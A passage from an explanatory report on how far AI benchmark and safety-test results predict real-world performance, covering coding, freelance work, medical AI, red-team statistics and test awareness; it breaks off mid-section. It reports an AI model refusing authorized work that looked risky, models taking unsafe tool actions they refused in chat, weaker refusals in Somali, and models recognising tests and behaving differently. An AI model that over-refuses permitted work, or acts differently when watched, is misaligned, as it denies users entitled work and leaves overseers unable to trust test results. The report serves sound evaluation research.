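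The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good work for arbitrary reasons equally often whether a model or a person wrote it. It also relies on only 47 repairs, so the true acceptance rate for human work could be between about 54% and 80%. The models' adjusted rate would be 39% at the low end of that range and 26% at the high end. Both are far below 56%, so inconsistent reviewing can't explain the whole gap.

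OpenAI's audit of the harder SWE-bench problems showed that automatic tests can also be too strict. But when the maintainers reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found a valid repair for only one problem.

The scoring rule also gave a distorted picture of progress. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, compared with 51 for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly more of its work. Many of Opus 4's repairs passed the tests but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed on only three more problems than Opus 4, but its code was better.

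The results don't show that models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a programmer usually gets comments from the maintainers and revises the work. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults.

The gap may be larger for bigger jobs. In an earlier METR comparison, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready for a project to accept. Human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the newer study. METR's own staff reviewed the earlier work, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

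### Research that its authors rejected

Automatic tests can show that an experiment's code runs, but not that the experiment answers the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

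These agents would have scored well on a benchmark that checked only the engineering. But two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, since agents that succeeded three times out of four would still fail twice in a row one time in sixteen. It would also help to know how often the same authors would reject a competent colleague's answer to their question. In METR's study, the maintainers' judgments would have made the models look worse than they were without the 47 human repairs for comparison.

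### Two measures of paid work

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark to cover paid work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks, from 44 occupations, on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). One task is to prepare a quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's and judged which was better or whether they were equally good. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The experts didn't know which work came from a model, although they could sometimes have guessed because, for example, Grok's work occasionally included its name.

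*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published soon afterwards, reported very different results. It tested AI systems on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. They included product animations, floor plans and web games. Evaluators judged whether a system's work was at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). These were low-priced, worth a combined $1,720 out of about $144,000 for all 240.

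*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two with a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts devised them | Experts devised them and made them hard for models | Freelancers had done most of them for clients |
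| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Text answers | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Marking | People compare the work with a professional's | An AI model checks it against a list of facts | People compare the work with a freelancer's |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The difference remains when the same model takes both tests. CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* reports that GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval, while Mazeika and colleagues found that it completed 1.7% of the freelance projects. Its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists it at 2.5% at a medium setting. GPT-5.2 scored 32 percentage points higher than GPT-5 on GDPval but completed only six freelance projects, compared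 with GPT-5's four.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Models probably do better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index mainly because of the type of output. They are better at text than at drawings, animations and 3D models, and GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Even in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, some systems matched the freelancers at writing reports, coding interactive charts, and some audio and image work. They failed at much of the rest in ways any client would notice. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house changed its appearance between views. About 36% of the deliverables were incomplete, and about 18% had corrupt, empty or unusable files.

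Brand and Burnham also mention that the freelance projects take people much longer, but this explanation now looks weaker. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, reports that models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones. A model may be unable to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet finish coding work in minutes that would take a person hours. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore limited evidence of how well a model will do other work.

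Both tests compare a model's work with a person's, so their scoring rules differ less than their scores do. But a GDPval expert may prefer the better of two flawed documents, while the freelance work also has to be good enough for a client to accept. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could recognise quality, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each rejected a random 97% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. When the evaluators compared two systems' work, they agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, which is stronger evidence.

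The large difference in scores could arise even if the two benchmarks measure related abilities, because one may be harder. On the curve used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, an improvement that adds 30 points near the middle of a benchmark's range adds only a few points near the bottom. GDPval could therefore have been a reasonable guide to whether models were improving at freelance work while being a very poor guide to whether they could do it.

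### The newest results

Scores on the freelance projects have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. This difference is well within the margin of error, which is about five points either way with 240 projects.

Better harnesses may account for some of the improvement. Brand and Burnham explain that the first systems had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. The newest had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. That budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. Extra time and software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only 3.75%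 after an earlier round of improvements. But nobody has published a comparison that separates the models' contribution from the harness's.

The 74% in the table is GPT-5.2 Pro's score on GDPval. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own version of the benchmark, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026, with a rating of 1,890. That rating comes from comparing models with one another, so it doesn't show how often Opus 4.8 would match a professional.

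Both benchmarks leave out some of the hardest parts of paid work. Clients often don't know exactly what they want, and a good freelancer finds out by asking. GDPval supplies all the information in the task description, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team. It also excludes some work that models are good at, such as programming the parts of a website that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser. A score of 15.8% on the index therefore isn't a good measure of how well a model does that kind of programming.

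### A judge that ranked well and measured badly

Having people mark freelance projects is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until the average success rate for four earlier models matched the 3.3% that human evaluators had found, then tried the judge on two new models.

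| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overstated both models' success more than twofold. One GPT-5.5 project shows how this can happen. The client asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture that came from an image generator instead of the model. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and an AI judge that struggles with 3D software may not open it.

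The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That would be good enough for a developer comparing versions of a system, but not for an authority deciding whether a system meets a fixed standard. Agreement on earlier models did not guarantee agreement on newer ones, which may be better at producing work that looks finished.

### Medical advice for the public

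These comparisons all leave out the person who asks an AI system for help and acts on the answer. In a randomized trial on medical advice, Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues measured how much that person matters. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of a patient's symptoms, from ten scenarios that doctors wrote. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

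When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than people without the models at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming conditions.

Both the participants and the models contributed to this. Participants often left out important symptoms when they described the problem. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but usually alongside other suggestions, and many participants didn't pick it out. A model that asked better questions and gave a clearer final answer might fix these problems, but one that only knew more medicine might not.

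The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict this result. Bean's team compared each model's score on questions about the relevant conditions with how well people did when they used the model. In some scenarios, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, far more than real people did, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. Relying on simulated users here would have made the models look much safer than they were, though they may help find obvious faults early.

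The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle such conversations better. The models were also weak at advising what to do when tested without members of the public, scoring 56.3%.

Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a tool based on GPT-4o at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool checked clinicians' notes during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. OpenAI took part in the research.

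Clinicians know which symptoms to record and can dismiss a bad suggestion, and the tool showed warnings without being asked. Even so, the clinicians ignored many warnings until the clinics' managers began coaching them. Results with the same model were therefore quite different depending on who used it and how they had learned to use it.

### Data from another hospital

Medical AI also includes more specialised systems that produce a diagnosis or a warning from a patient's data. A well-known early failure was a program that warned hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, which makes patient record software for many American hospitals, supplied the program. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not cleared it.

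Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's program for predicting sepsis on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random scoring would do this half the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but in Michigan the program did so 63% of the time.

At the threshold the hospital used for its alerts, the program missed 67% of sepsis cases. It alerted on 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj write that all of these alerts were incorrect, but about one in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. In just 7% of sepsis cases, the program flagged a patient whose doctors hadn't given antibiotics in time, so doctors rarely learned anything useful from it.

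Different patients and working practices probably explain part of the fall. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently, which may explain some of it too. A hospital could address both problems by running a program on its own patients for a few months without showing staff its warnings, then comparing those warnings with what happened to the patients.

A Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease shows how a good result on stored data can be repeated in real clinics. In tests on stored photographs from Thailand, it found about 97% of patients whose disease was serious enough for referral to a specialist, and correctly cleared about 96% of the others. But those tests used only photographs that were clear enough to assess.

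When nurses began to use the system in Thai clinics, it rejected 21% of their first 1,838 photographs, many of them taken in poor light. A later study, which screened 7,940 people in nine Thai clinics, found that the system detected 91% of patients with a more severe form of the disease and correctly cleared 95% of those without it. Tests on stored photographs had therefore predicted the system's accuracy on usable photographs fairly well, but they could not predict how often the photographs taken in clinics would be usable.

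AI has succeeded even more clearly in breast screening. In a 2019 comparison on stored mammograms, an AI system was about as accurate as the average of 101 radiologists. A Swedish trial then randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI-supported group, a newer version of the system marked suspicious areas and chose which scans needed a second radiologist.

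In the trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.0 without it. The rate of false alarms was similar, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Slightly fewer women in the AI group had a cancer appear between screenings. Mammograms are fairly standardised, and radiologists still made the decisions, so the work was close to the test. The result is good evidence for using the system to assist radiologists, but not for letting it work alone.

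### Medical devices after approval

Few authorised AI devices have evidence of this quality. Most reach the American market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often doesn't require a new clinical study. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%), and evidence from a randomised trial for only 22 (about 4%).

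Some of the missing evidence may exist in confidential files. Not every device needs a randomized trial. If a program only measures the size of an organ on a scan, testers can compare its results with careful manual measurements. A program that changes which patients a doctor treats needs more evidence, because its benefit depends on what the doctor does with the result.

Recalls give some idea of how AI devices perform after authorisation. Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) looked at 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that more thorough testing beforehand could have found many of the faults.

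The researchers also report that most of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. This doesn't show that trials prevent recalls, because few AI devices of any kind have been through one. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure. Many require only a software update, and faults are more likely to be noticed in a widely used device than in a little-used one. A more informative study would compare each device's accuracy in hospitals a year after approval with the figure its maker gave the regulator.

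### When the users change

An accurate device can also change the people who rely on it, which a test of the device alone would miss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for finding growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In examinations done without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have become less observant after getting used to the help. But the centres didn't assign patients at random, and the doctors' workload or mix of patients could also have changed.

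Experience with AI may also improve results. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools later that year, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), while newly recruited programmers took about 4% less.

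Even these figures may be too low, because many programmers kept tasks out of the experiment that they were unwilling to do without AI, and those may have been the tasks where it helped most. Both the tools and the programmers' skill in using them had changed since the first trial, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The slowdown measured in early 2025 was no longer a reliable guide to what the same programmers could do with AI less than a year later.

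## Do safety test results hold in other deployment settings?

A few good performances are strong evidence that a system can do something. A safety certificate is harder to support because it claims that the system will not do certain things, whoever uses it and whatever tools and data they connect it to. An examiner can find out whether a deck officer can berth a ship by watching her do it. But if she stays awake through a hundred watches, he still can't be sure that she will never fall asleep on one, and she may have stayed awake because he was there.

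Testers also can't list every setting in advance. Customers may give a model tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it, or use it in a language nobody on the test team speaks.

### No failures in a thousand trials

If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is less than 5% when *p* is above about 3/*n*, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this rule in 1983.

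After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. If people then use the model a million times, the test result is consistent with anything from no failures to about 3,000. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

The rule holds only if the trials resemble a random sample of real use. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that without evidence linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on failures in use. A model could fail on a kind of request that rarely appears in the test but makes up most of what its users ask.

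Kaur compared two common sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. On a measure of how similar their wording was, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the users' messages. This gap is expected because most users don't ask for anything harmful. Real attackers may write much more like the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of their requests that could be used to check this.

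The trials must also be independent, but test prompts often come in families that share a template. Suppose the 1,000 prompts consist of 40 families of 25, and results within a family correlate at 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 294 independent trials. The limit rises to roughly 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. If the scoring method also misses half of the harmful outputs, the limit doubles to roughly 2%.

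It can even be unclear what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful, which is the figure users need because they receive individual responses.

### When a clean result is strong evidence

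Kaur nevertheless defends these tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless. A modest benchmark is enough to rule out fairly common failures. The table shows the chance that a model with a given failure rate would pass without any failures.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result in 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result in 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
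|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | almost 0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | about 300,000 |

AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that fails on one request in 100 would almost certainly fail at least once during the test. Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, which is enough for a 95% chance of detecting a failure at that rate. None is large enough to give the same chance if the model fails on one request in 1,000.

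The same clean result can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on which failure rates are being compared. Suppose an authority wants to know whether a model fails on 1% or 0.5% of harmful requests. A run of 520 prompts with no failures shifts the odds by about 14 to 1 towards the lower rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run shifts the odds by only 1.3 to 1. One failure in the 520 prompts would instead shift them by 1.5 to 1 towards the higher rate.

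For rare failures, skilled testers can provide more evidence than extra prompts. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the best of them change their approach as they learn about the model. Suppose a red team would find a serious flaw in 90% of unsafe models but in only 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is acceptable increase ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 trials without a failure to shift the odds as much towards a failure rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

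If a red team also finds fault with 85% of acceptable models, then finding nothing is much weaker evidence that a model is acceptable, favoring that conclusion by only about 1.5 to 1. Kaur made up these percentages as an illustration. Developers could measure how often their red teams catch flawed models by testing the teams on models with known flaws, but Kaur says almost none publish the results.

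Kaur works at a security company's research lab, and such companies may benefit from demand for expert testing. But anyone can check the arithmetic, which Kaur calls elementary. The failure rates are assumptions, because developers publish few real ones. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for failure rates of one in 100 but far too small for rates of one in 10,000. This broad conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values assumed.

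### From chat to tools

Developers do most of their safety training and testing on what a model writes. A model with tools can also send money or change a record, and it may carry out a request that it would refuse in a conversation.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often this happens in five openly available models. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in a plain chat version and in versions where the model had tools, such as those for transferring money or changing a student's grade. A program checked the model's actions against a list of 20 forbidden ones, including acting without a required approval.

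The table covers the harmful requests and the ordinary tool version. Its last three columns count only requests that the model had refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe action with tools, all instructions | Neutral instructions only | Instructions with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
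| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen took unsafe actions more than twice as often as Llama when they had tools. A chat test would have missed this difference. Safety reminders in the deployer's instructions cut Gemma's rate of unsafe actions from 25% to 3% but hardly changed Mistral's, so even a test with tools may not predict how a model behaves under another company's instructions.

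Command R's rate was low partly because it often didn't use tools at all, even for harmless requests. It used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe. It used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The tool versions of the prompts named particular tools, so the wording changed as well as the setting. The main measure also compares a single chat response with a single attempt using tools, and a model that refuses inconsistently might have complied if asked again in chat. Both problems could make the effect of tools look larger than it is.

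To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues measured an internal signal that accompanies refusal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, unsafe actions were more likely when it was weaker. For most of the models, restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only a minority of the unsafe actions. When it did prevent one, the model usually took no action.

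Stronger models show the same problem to a smaller degree. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Every model refused fewer harmful requests when it used tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused the most without tools, but the share it failed to refuse rose from 13.6% to 18.1% with them. Tool use therefore reversed at least 5% of its refusals, and the share could be higher if it also led the model to refuse some requests it hadn't refused before.

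Models can also be too cautious with tools. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 combinations of model and harness on tasks where apparent risk did not match permission. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of actions that looked routine but were unauthorized, but it completed only 28.7% of tasks that looked risky but were authorized. A test that counted only harmful actions would give GPT-5.5 an excellent score without measuring how much authorized work it failed to complete.

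### Longer tasks

A single answer gives a model one chance to do harm, while a long task may give it hundreds. Suppose a model completes 1,000 single-step tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be up to 0.3% per step. If steps fail independently, a 200-step task could then have up to a 45% chance of at least one failure.

The steps in a real task aren't independent. A model that refuses at the start never reaches the later steps, and a model that has accepted one bad assumption may repeat the mistake. The real risk could be well below or above this calculation, and only tests on long tasks can measure it. Gupta and colleagues gave their models no planning system or memory, so their results don't cover such tasks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that failures in tool use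 and in reasoning over several steps remain largely unexplored.

Long tasks are also harder to test well, because testers have to simulate the people and systems the agent deals with. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes research in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer. In another case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. Such an agent also takes no harmful actions, so it could look both safe and fairly capable.

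Caban argues that such weaknesses multiply. If writing the tasks preserves 70% of a test's validity, simulating the users 80% and marking the results 75%, only 42% remains. This is only a rough model, since validity has no unit and the three kinds of error may overlap or partly cancel out, but it is a good reason to check each stage separately.

### Between languages

Developers have done much of their safety training in English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four small open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the English requests but only 5% to 60% of the Somali ones. Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 in English and 7 in Somali.

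A missing refusal doesn't always mean a harmful answer, because a model that barely understands Somali may produce nonsense. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined 23 languages and also found fewer refusals in those with less training text. But the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in these languages, usually quite accurately, so poor understanding can't fully explain why the models often didn't refuse.

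Other models' refusal rates hardly change between languages, at least widely used ones. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine language configurations, some of which switched parts of the request into Spanish or Chinese. Both languages have far more training text than Somali, so this result doesn't show how often the model would refuse harmful requests in Somali.

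A change of language sometimes even makes models more cautious. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared English with Korean using 1,235 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about national security and public safety. The models produced less harmful material in Korean, although the researchers had expected requests about Korean places and institutions to get past safeguards designed around Western examples.

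Part of this effect came from the prompts' elaborate wording. When the researchers used direct requests, a small reduction remained for closed models, but open models became less safe in Korean than in English. An authority therefore can't just adjust English results by a fixed amount. It has to test the languages people will use. A small sample in each would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the Somali one.

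Averages over many kinds of harm can also mislead. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that, in an exercise where people checked an AI judge's ratings, safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the difference depended on the type of harm. Protection of intellectual property held up best, and resistance to deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards was weakest.

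### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests, although nobody programmed the model to do so. Researchers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in several ways.

The simplest way to find out whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The models scored between 76% and 89% on the same kind of measure as in the sepsis study, where guessing gives 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

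Small choices affect these figures. All the models tended to judge sessions with Claude to be more like real use, and which model was in the session accounted for about 11% of the variation in their judgments. Asking every model the same questions also understated some models' ability by up to 8 percentage points.

The scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, which may differ from what they notice unprompted during a test. Researchers therefore also search models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite the 2025 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. The actual rate of recognition could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

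When researchers altered the internal signals that accompany a model's awareness of being tested, its safety-related behaviour changed. This is the best evidence that such awareness affects behaviour.

Evaluation awareness weakens the 3/*n* rule. Suppose a model would fail in 1% of real uses, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would fail only 0.2% of tests, and would have about a one in seven chance of passing 1,000 in a row. If it recognised none, the chance would be about one in 23,000.

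In this example, the limit has to be divided by 0.2, the share of tests that the model doesn't recognise. Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the failure rate in use could therefore be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 failures in a million uses. If a model recognised every test, more trials would not lower the limit. For a real model, nobody knows how many tests it recognises or how much that changes its behaviour.

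Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes it is in a simulation may act harmfully because it expects no consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that the effect depends on what kind of test a model thinks it is taking, and that models were more likely to comply with a request when their reasoning treated it as a test of capability. The overall rate at which models mention being tested is therefore a poor guide to how far a safety score is wrong, or in which direction.

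*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on 37 open models. It also asks whether models recognise testing itself or only familiar benchmark formats. If they react only to the format, rewriting the tests to look like ordinary requests might solve much of the problem, but if they notice that a situation is artificial, testers would need real tasks or records of real use.

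### What safety benchmarks cover

Even a model that behaves the same everywhere may be dangerous in ways that nobody tested. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The sorting model's labels agreed well with experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

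On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned false statements presented as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. These categories overlap, so the shares can't be added. Only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

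Caban repeats this last result as applying to "the entire public benchmark corpus", but the study covered only six benchmarks. The largest, MMLU, supplied 115,700 of the questions. It is an exam in 57 academic subjects, so it wouldn't be expected to test for evading oversight. Prandi and colleagues also list SecureBio among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used, but didn't include it in the six. The study is good evidence that popular general benchmarks can't establish safety from the gravest risks, but it doesn't show that developers never tested for them.

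The categories with many questions are also weaker than their question counts suggest. A wrong answer to a history question counted as a tendency to make things up, although the model may not have known the answer. Most of the questions on handling images and sound contained only text.

Safety benchmarks have gaps too. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% tested only known risks with prepared examples, and just 34% listed the risks they left out. About 79% scored safety mainly as pass or fail, so a rude remark and usable instructions for a weapon could count as equal failures.

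A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For example, a model might refuse 98% of requests of each of two harmful kinds. If one kind makes up one in 1,000 real requests and the other one in 100,000, a million uses would include about 20 failures of the first kind and 0.2 of the second. The less common kind may still matter more if a single failure could kill many people, so an authority would also need to consider severity.

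In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. For their companies' own safety evaluations, those in industry relied on red-teaming, usage records and user feedback, which they could update as problems appeared. They didn't use published benchmarks for this. One interviewee worried that benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety, and another thought companies often published them for publicity.

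Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He expected models to learn any prompt he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each set of prompts. Others had no plans for updates, partly because of the cost. One didn't know whether anybody was using his benchmark. Five people recruited through the researchers' professional network and social media can't represent the field, but their accounts help explain how a benchmark can remain in use after its authors stop maintaining it.

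### Novices in a laboratory

Safety tests can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one. Leading language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern in a laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The others had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

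Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models had scored well on tests but did not give novices a large advantage. They ran without the separate safety filters that companies often add, so those filters can't explain the result.

AI may still have helped, though. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of people without it. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

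The range is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often couldn't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, whereas experts write benchmark questions. About 40% of participants with AI access never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. These explanations resemble those from the medical advice trial.

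The result applies to beginners with four hours of training in using AI and to models from mid-2025, since overtaken by newer ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because a trained biologist or someone with better tools might gain more. A repeat with current models should include easier intermediate goals, so that the comparison doesn't depend on nine successes among 153 people.

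## What can a certificate for an AI system properly state?

A deck officer's certificate names a person, and the same person later stands the watch. It is less obvious what an AI system's certificate should name. An authority could certify a model, a model with its harness and safeguards, or the procedures of the company that built it. A model can produce very different results with its harness and safeguards than without them.

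### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

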